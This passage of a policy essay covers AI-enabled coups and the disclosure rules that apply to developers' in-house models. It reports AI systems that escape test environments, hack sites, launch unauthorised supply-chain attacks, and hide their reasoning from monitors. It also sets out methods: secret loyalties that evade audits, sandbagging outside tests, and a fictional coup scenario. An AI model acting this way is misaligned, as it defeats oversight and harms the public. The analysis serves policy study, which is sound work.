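
American law does not punish a company for being far ahead of its competitors. Prosecutors have to show that it gained or kept a monopoly by shutting others out. Refusing to sell to competitors is often legal, and Brookings notes that under a Supreme Court ruling even a monopolist can sometimes do so. Brookings favors a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one.

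European law is somewhat stricter and may require a dominant company to give rivals access to something they cannot compete without. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, expects disputes over access if one closed model wins the market and no workable alternative exists. He wants courts to set a high bar for ordering access, so that companies keep investing in new models. A rival would also have to know that a better model existed before it could ask for access.

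Buying up chips is a more promising target for antitrust enforcement. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* cites the American government's past accusation that the aluminium maker Alcoa bought more bauxite and water power than it needed, to keep them from competitors. A developer could answer that it was using every chip, which would probably be true, since it would have AI workers to run and experiments waiting.

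Competition lawyers disagree about whether to act early. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi warn about firms that dominate one layer of the industry, such as chips or models, and extend their power into the next. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) opposes pre-emptive rules. He sees the deals between big technology companies and AI developers as an efficient division of labour, in which the technology companies supply money and computing power and the developers build models. His argument is persuasive for partnerships that regulators can inspect, but it does not cover a developer that needs no partner.

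Companies that slow down together are easier to challenge in court than one company that secretly speeds up. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that this made their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had also written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. A company that secretly sped up alone would have made no agreement to challenge and no public statements to quote in court.

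## How could an unreleased lead become political or military power?

A developer that had grown rich from a hidden lead would still be subject to laws that other people make and enforce. It could try to influence those people or do without them. The central idea of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups is that advanced AI would make the second option possible.

### Why rulers have needed other people

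Even a dictator cannot guard every building or collect every tax himself. Forethought argues that this has always limited power, because soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to help. One of its examples comes from 1973, when the American attorney general resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. (The third official in line did obey, so refusal does not always stop a leader, but it can make an order very costly.)

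Coups also need cooperation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to argue that most soldiers side with whoever they expect to win, because they do not want to fight their own comrades. A small force can therefore succeed if other soldiers believe the outcome is already settled. Forethought cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. Such coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be.

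Controlling the army may not be enough to keep power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler could ignore people who refused to cooperate. Forethought has in mind systems far more capable than those of 2025. They would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and could run robots that replace soldiers.

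### Three risk factors

Forethought describes singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one leader, as the most visible danger. It does not expect this by default, since many people will want AI systems to follow the law. But laws and orders leave gaps. In one of its examples, a company trains an AI system to work as an engineer and follow any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits as well, and managers reply that these would hurt productivity. If the chief executive later tells the system to do something unethical but legal, it complies.

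A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system would still do its official job well. Forethought thinks leaders inside AI companies are the most likely to create one. An executive whose research staff were all AI could order them to build the loyalty into the next model without any other human knowing, and that model could pass it on to its successors. The first insertion would be the hardest because other models or people might notice it. After that, the compromised systems would build and check the new ones.

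Exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities, is the risk factor that follows most directly from a hidden lead. It does not require any government to adopt the company's AI. Forethought expects companies to restrict dangerous capabilities even among their own staff, and chief executives to exempt themselves. Automation would also replace the researchers who now need the best model for their work. The company's leaders could then hide its capabilities, for instance by instructing a secretly loyal model to do badly on outside tests.

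These factors make each other worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could give models secret loyalties that nobody else had the skill to find. Such a model could in turn give that person good advice and everyone else slightly worse advice.

Forethought shows how they might combine in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The American government merges frontier AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation can detect this loyalty, because the project is well ahead of every competitor. The military then fills its forces with equipment these systems designed. When the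 president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves does not start out wanting to rule, and each step seems to him a reasonable precaution. But the state also helps him a great deal by giving him a monopoly, removing his competitors and buying his weapons. A company chief would have to get all of that some other way.

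### Can anyone build a secret loyalty today?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a crude version of a secretly loyal AI. They trained three small open models to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models were meant to behave normally in all other conversations. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that lacked the trigger.

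Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models as an outside auditor might, without seeing how they worked inside. Auditors never found the secret loyalty when they knew only that one might exist, or when they knew what triggered it but not whom it served. When they knew the politician's name, their techniques succeeded between 0 and 17% of the time, though each was tried only 30 times. An automated auditing tool did no better without the name.

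Reading the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for anything worrying. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more. In an earlier auditing exercise that Forethought cites, teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team without access failed to find it.

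This is a problem for outside audits of a company whose leaders are the suspects, because those leaders control the training data. But the experiment is far from the Reeves case. Its models were small and had learned one kind of behaviour in one kind of situation. A model with a full secret loyalty would have to work out what served its master in circumstances nobody had trained it for. Davidson said in the interview that current models were too unreliable for a company to count on getting away with this.

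### What a company could do alone

A person could use AI to turn existing armed forces against the state, build a private force, or win office and then dismantle the checks on that office.

Someone could use AI to take control of a state's existing forces only after the state had given autonomous weapons an important role. A head of state could then argue openly that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. A company has no such authority, so it would need a secret loyalty or a way to break into the systems. Davidson sees several obstacles to this. An automated army would contain hundreds of specialised systems, and the company's model would have to help design them so that all of them stayed under its control. Military contractors and officers, who already worry about Chinese spies, would be checking the designs. The secret would also have to last, because someone could invent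 a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the plot.

A private force is the only one of these that a company might build by itself. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research and then everything else, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make small armed drones and uses them to take over the capital. Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a company to make weapons in secret from the start. It expects opposition to any company that gained this much industrial power. Secrecy could not hide the factories, but Forethought adds that subsidiaries, firms owned by allies and misleading accounts could obscure how much the chief executive controlled.

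Dismantling checks on power from within requires holding office, so a company could supply tools and advice but could not do it alone. Davidson's main historical example is Venezuela, where elected leaders turned a fairly healthy democracy into an authoritarian state over many years. He also names Hungary. AI would help such a leader by making surveillance easier, letting the government enforce laws selectively against opponents, and replacing officials who might refuse orders, including those who run elections.

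Secrecy matters least when a political leader takes power in public and claims to be within the law. It could still help him if he alone had a developer's best model to plan with. This is partly why Kokotajlo's prediction that a company would quietly tell the White House about its lead is worrying.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, about the same as his figure for an AI takeover, and calls the number "very made up". He thinks the risk is larger in autocracies such as China and Russia, where rulers already hold most of the power. For the United States, he thinks it likely that a few companies will have superhuman AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. At 40% for each of these two steps, the chance is 16%.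 He added that the total should perhaps be higher, because a president and a company are separate threats.

### Amodei on companies like his own

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei includes AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and admits that this is awkward for someone who runs one. He ranks AI companies fourth by severity of threat, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres.

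Amodei's reasons fit the division above fairly well. AI companies have the data centres, the best models, the most expertise in using them, and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what an AI-powered autocracy would need is illegal for a company to build, or at least "exceedingly suspicious". As an exception, he says a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

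He does not think ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can control such companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their products into propaganda. The first two promises would address a private force and exclusive access. Outsiders could notice a weapons stockpile, but only insiders would know who was using the computers.

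The ranking depends on who already has an army and a police force. Placing companies last is convenient for Amodei, who heads one, but Davidson, who has no AI company to defend, also considers established autocrats the likelier danger. Amodei has expressed unease elsewhere, saying in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026) that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading these companies.

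### Persuasion

The evidence is best on persuasion, a power Amodei says companies already have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which an AI model or a human tried to change the minds of members of the public. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a debater moved people's agreement with a policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while a conversation with AI moved it by about 13.

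After the debaters spent eight hours training against the AI that had beaten them, the gap narrowed to about 4 points. It disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. The AI's edge seems to come from giving people more information than any person could type in the same time. The AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did, so the effect extends beyond survey answers.

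*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertising in experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

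Both groups measured opinions immediately after conversations that participants had agreed to have. Outside a study, voters can end the conversation, will also hear from the other side, and may return to their earlier views within weeks. These results show that AI can be more persuasive than a person or an advertisement, but they fall far short of showing that its owner could win an election.

Persuasion experiments also provide little evidence that exclusive access to a model is an advantage. The University of Oxford (2025), which helped run an earlier set, reports that very small models anyone can download can become as persuasive as the largest private ones after some extra training. Those experiments covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues, according to *How do AI models persuade?* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. If a small public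 model persuades as well as a secret one, a developer's advantage comes from its audience.

A company could use that audience by quietly changing how its public chatbot talks about politics. Davidson accuses Elon Musk of having already done this by altering Grok's instructions so that it promotes political views he likes. If Davidson is right, the case is mildly reassuring, since people noticed. But a more capable hidden model could design a subtler slant and test it on small groups of users first.

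### Lobbying, advice and stolen secrets

Lobbying is legal, so a company could do it openly. A developer with a secret lead could use AI to draft bills, find weak points in proposed rules and plan campaigns. Forethought suggests that the developer might ask for limits on its rivals in the name of national security. Delaying new rules would often be enough, because blocking a law is usually easier than passing one, and every month of delay would extend the lead.

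How much a hidden model would help is uncertain. Davidson expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because nobody can check a political plan as quickly as a computer can check a proof. A company far ahead in AI research might therefore have only a modest advantage in politics, at least at first.

Officials could also come to depend on one company's advice. Stix and colleagues described a government that gradually loses control this way without anyone breaking a rule. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser because it is the best, and plotters hack it and have it tell everyone that a coup already has the military's support. Singh thinks each soldier's belief about what the others will do decides a coup, and the plotters would be manipulating those beliefs.

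A milder abuse might never come to light. An AI adviser could slightly favour the company that made it whenever officials asked about contracts or regulation, and no single answer would look wrong. Officials could get some protection by asking a second company's model the same question, but less if the first company's model were much better, because its unusual answers might seem cleverer.

A developer could use hacking to steal secrets from rivals or governments. Forethought worries that a leading company might sabotage competitors' training runs or plant secret loyalties in their models. Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, and read and understand the world's electronic communications.

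The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI was rapidly overtaking expert baselines and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself, it might have been the only one to know about many of the software flaws that its partners found, and nobody would have been repairing them.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence of a model exceeding its orders, not of a company plotting, but a model that makes such attacks unprompted could presumably also make them when asked.

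Secrecy probably matters more for hacking than for persuasion, because defenders who know what a new model can do will repair their systems before they are attacked. But hacking is a crime, and the victims would be governments and companies that employ people to look for intruders. An executive who ordered it would risk prison for information that might soon be out of date.

### Could the state simply stop it?

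Companies, unlike states, have no armies. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could order Anthropic to suspend access to its newest model. It can also arrest executives, seize data centres and cut off their electricity. As long as soldiers and police are human, these powers are a nearly decisive reason to doubt that a company could seize power alone. That reason doesn't apply to a president or general who already commands the force, and it weakens as armies automate.

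It also assumes that the government acts in time. Forethought notes that antitrust cases often take years and that governments have few legal powers to deal quickly with a single company. If a government thought the developer was an ordinary technology company, it would have no reason to hurry.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a more general form of the objection. Concentrated power does not by itself mean a permanent loss of control, so anyone predicting one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that strikes and mass disobedience stop working once AI does the work, and that the new ruler could then replace even his own allies. Until then, courts, elections and strikes would still work, so much depends on how far automation had gone before anyone tried to undo the takeover.

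Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country from using AI for conquest, since powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable warning satellites. A country might also conquer through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. A government would likewise have no clear moment to act as one of its own companies gained influence.

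Factories and weapons also take time to build. Forethought expects robots to shorten this time greatly, and cites an estimate that mass production could cut the cost of running a humanoid robot from about $18 an hour in 2025 to less than $1. But in an essay on economic growth, it assumed that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives. Though a coup would need far less machinery than a whole economy, a private force would still take many months to build, and a software lead may last only a few. A private force is therefore the least convincing use of a short lead.

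### Could rivals stop it?

Other developers are close behind, and their models could find the hidden flaws, write the counter-arguments and design the defences. Amodei accepts that defences against drones, hacking and propaganda may exist, but thinks they will need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. For him, the outcome depends on whether power stays balanced, and he worries that AI which improves itself could let the leader pull far ahead. Even if power stayed balanced, several AI powers might deter each other while each oppressed its own people.

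Davidson thinks even one other strong company would help a great deal. The two could examine each other's models for secret loyalties. An army could use one company's system to control a robot and let the other's shut it down, so plotters would need to corrupt both. A competitor can provide this check only if its models are good enough to understand the leader's, which a large hidden lead would prevent.

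### Would the AI refuse?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to requests for help gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost any, 14.5% of those in which someone lost power but the user gained none, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from someone else. For requests of this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when an individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would.

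The models seem to treat a power grab as worse than ordinary ambition, but they still helped with more than half of the requests that would have reduced a society's power. This is less alarming than it sounds because the requests mentioned no particular method, included fictional settings and office rivalries, and rarely resembled a request to overthrow a government. The researchers had also turned off the models' ability to reason before answering. Refusal rates for the power-shifting requests ranged from 1% to 35% across models.

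Developers can make their models refuse more. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, every chatbot complied when asked to change people's minds about ordinary political issues such as immigration or the minimum wage.

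All of this concerns models on sale. A company decides what its models refuse, so an executive could use an in-house version trained to comply with everything. Forethought adds that a plotter with a good AI adviser could look for legal arguments that would persuade other AI systems to go along. Those systems would often know less about recent events than a human officer, which makes them easier to deceive. Refusals therefore protect better against outsiders and junior employees than against the person in charge.

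### Could the plotter trust the AI?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that an AI that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else can also hide its own aims from the chief executive. He asked whether an executive who had a comfortable life and was 95% sure of the system would go ahead with the plot, given a 5% chance of handing the world to an AI.

Davidson replied that being able to deceive is different from wanting to. The company could have taught the model to pass particular outside tests while keeping better tests of its own that the model had never seen. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme on their own. Whoever builds a secret loyalty can put a huge research effort into it, while a scheming model would have to work out its situation and pass every test without practice.

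Someone planning a coup would want to spread his AI through the military faster than a cautious company would, since a rival's systems might otherwise stand in the way. Davidson concedes that fear of misalignment might hold such a person back, but he takes only limited comfort from this because he expects companies to push their AI into everything anyway.

The reports about unreleased models strengthen Filan's objection. If some of the most advanced ones hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, as Mills's sources said, an executive would be foolish to rely on them for a coup. Davidson's argument also assumes that the company's private tests can catch a deceptive model. If they can't, the executive may be wrongly confident that the AI is loyal.

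## What must developers disclose about AI they use only in-house?

A government's power to arrest executives or cut off a data centre's electricity is of little use if officials don't know that a developer has pulled ahead. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that cover, or may cover, AI that companies use only internally. The rules mostly address accidents and weapons, and none of those in force clearly requires a developer to report how fast its research is going.

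### California

SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must cover models they use only in-house.

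Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The office receives them in confidence, and *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. The amendments that weakened the bill include one that removed a duty to publish risk assessments of in-house models and another that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly, 2025).

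A developer could give the state every summary SB 53 requires without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed, because the summaries cover catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do this in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Faster research is not one of these, and neither is most of what Forethought fears, since an AI that helps an executive seize power is doing what a human told it to do.

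Developers must also publish a report on each new model, but only when they make it available to outsiders. In published documents they may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A developer hardly needs to black out anything in the confidential summaries, because it writes them itself and can leave things out.

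Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. At the $140 billion a year that Brookings reported, OpenAI would spend that much about every four minutes. Nobody routinely checks the reports either. ARI, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

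OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but California said the breach did not meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Lawmakers narrowed the definition in 2025, in the same round of amendments that lowered the penalty.

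SB 53's supporters see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may be too late. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose enough for others to judge the results. Even so, the paper calls for California to address recursive self-improvement next.

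California may require developers to disclose more about automated AI research. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 officials recommended independent testing throughout a model's training and development, transparency about automated AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. None of these proposals is law, but the one on automated research would directly address the gap in SB 53.

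### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that late changes brought it closer to California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and public reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's law therefore also does not cover research speed.

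The final version of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to send their quarterly summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, which California does not require. The office may share the summaries with other agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Privately held developers must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, so the state would at least know who stands to gain from a hidden lead.

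The office may write new reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency, so it could perhaps make developers report research acceleration without another law. But the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trained a model elsewhere and let only its staff in California use it could argue that the Act does not apply.

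Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Employees who want to report

An employee might tell the state what a company's summary left out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but not to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter.

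California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group, and the Assembly's list of changes shows that contractors lost their protection. An engineer who noticed that new models were arriving twice as fast would probably not be covered. The speed-up also would not count as a danger under the law or as a breach of it. New York's Act has no whistleblower section.

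Older laws might protect this engineer better. California protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. Federal law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that a company has misled investors, and sometimes pays them. But it isn't illegal for research to go faster than expected, so the engineer would need evidence that the company had lied about it.

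### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines than the American state laws, but it is less clear whether it covers in-house models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers report to regulators under the European rules, whereas SB 53 makes them publish reports on the models they release.

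The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, before they put a model on the market, a detailed report on its risks.

The Code comes closer to addressing research speed than the state laws do. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks. It also expects them to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. A developer whose research had doubled in speed should bring those dates forward, and an official who noticed might ask why. But the AI Office has to protect trade secrets, and the public would see summaries at most.

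All this depends on whether the Act covers a model that the developer uses only internally, and the text supports two readings. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, exempts a developer's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that internal use counts when it is essential to a product, as it seems to be when a model writes most of the code for the next chatbot.

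A developer could reply that a recital cannot add duties that the articles leave out. The Act also excludes models used only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Building the next model is research in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether it counts as "scientific" research when the aim is a commercial product. Kwon and Casper list this kind of uncertainty about scope among the main gaps in current regulation.

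The dispute matters most for a model that the company never sells, or runs only outside Europe. It matters less for a model that the company later sells, because the Code expects signatories to manage risks over a model's whole life, including before release. A developer that had kept such a model in-house for six months would eventually have to account for that period.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026.

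### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks:

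1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

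The Accord applies to models that no customer has used, because its first layer includes training. Under the fourth layer, auditors would report to the committee, which would help because directors otherwise see only what executives choose to show them. But the Accord mainly covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers and models that hack other systems, so an auditor could approve every control without asking how fast research was going. The signatories also did not promise to publish the reports or send them to the government.

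The Accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

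### What investors must learn

Securities law, though meant to protect investors, may require developers to disclose more about research speed than any AI law does. A company that offers shares to the American public must disclose the main risks of the investment and any known trends likely to affect its finances. A fact is legally material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. At a company that sells AI, a lasting doubling of research speed would almost certainly be material.

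People who buy shares in the offering can sue the company if the filing contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules required, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. This gives companies a strong reason to mention bad news, even in a document meant to sell shares. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

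A publicly traded company normally reports every quarter. Between reports it must promptly announce certain events, such as a change of chief executive or a serious cyberattack, but a research breakthrough is not one of them. If research doubled in speed on 1 January, the first quarterly report to cover it might not appear until about 10 May. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not break the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, so shareholders who sue under it have to show that the omission made something the company did say misleading.

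These rules don't require a developer to measure how much AI speeds up its research, let anyone check the figure, or explain how it might use a lead over its rivals. A phrase as vague as "significantly faster" might satisfy them.

Private companies have to disclose far less. They may not defraud the people who buy their shares, but they file no quarterly reports, and their investors get only the information they can negotiate for. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the delay also postpones its duty to report to the public.

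### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ widely in how they treat models that stay in-house.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that it grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, whose core Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced as a bill on 23 July. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office says the earlier draft required large developers to publish a framework covering decisions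 about both internal and external deployment. Like the state laws, the draft tied the public report on each model to deployment. An outsider would learn how a company decides whether to use a model in-house, but not that it had started to do so.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, only release requires approval, so a developer that kept its model in-house would have no reason to apply. The bill could even encourage secrecy, since developers could avoid the approval process by keeping their models in-house.

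Of the three, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would do the most to regulate internal use. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI, could also make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Officials would have to know how fast a developer's models were improving to enforce such a limit, and the Act is the only one of the three that would regulate research speed itself. It would also bring civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety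 Legislation* (2026).

The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, but that liability would not deter an executive whose model acts as he intends.

The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the Act would take 18 months to come into force. In that time, a developer working at twice its old pace would make three years of ordinary progress. Even a quarterly report can come too late, because a developer working at five times the ordinary pace gains a year on rivals who have not sped up every three months.

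The table below assumes that a developer doubles its research speed with a model it uses only in-house, that nothing goes visibly wrong, and that the developer follows the letter of each rule but discloses nothing more.

| Rule | Who would learn of the doubling | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably nobody; the emergency office, if the company links the speed-up to a catastrophic risk | About three months |
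| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably nobody; the Department of Financial Services, on the same condition or if it adds a reporting rule | About three months |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office, if the Act covers the model and the company revises its forecasts | At the next update of the framework, or when the model goes on sale |
| White House Accord | A committee of the company's board, if the auditors look at research speed | No deadline |
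| Securities law, listed company | Investors and the public, perhaps in vague terms | Up to about four months |
| Securities law, private company | Private investors, if they ask | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, on the terms of the earlier draft | Probably nobody | No deadline |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, if it asks about speed when the company seeks approval for a release | Never, if the company doesn't release the model |
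| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Soon after in-house use begins, but only once the rules are in force, about 18 months after the Act passes |

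## What if security agencies are told and legislatures are not?

Several of these rules would inform only officials. California's emergency office receives its summaries in confidence, the EU's AI Office has to protect trade secrets, and government evaluators inside a company would presumably report to the Commerce Department. A developer could obey every rule and keep part of the government well informed while the legislature knew nothing.

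If the danger is a company's chief executive acting alone, telling only the security agencies is much better than complete secrecy, because an agency that knows about the company's lead can warn the president in time. If the danger is the president, it may be worse, because security agencies answer to him and he can use a secret that a company shares with them. Congress can pass a law against what he is doing, refuse to fund it or remove him, and the House of Commons can bring down a British government, but legislators cannot use these powers against something they don't know about.

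In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects the White House to be a valuable ally for a secretive developer. It could help prevent leaks and discredit leakers, and he doubts any other part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval. The president could not judge the company's safety case himself, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak.

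### How an agency comes to know

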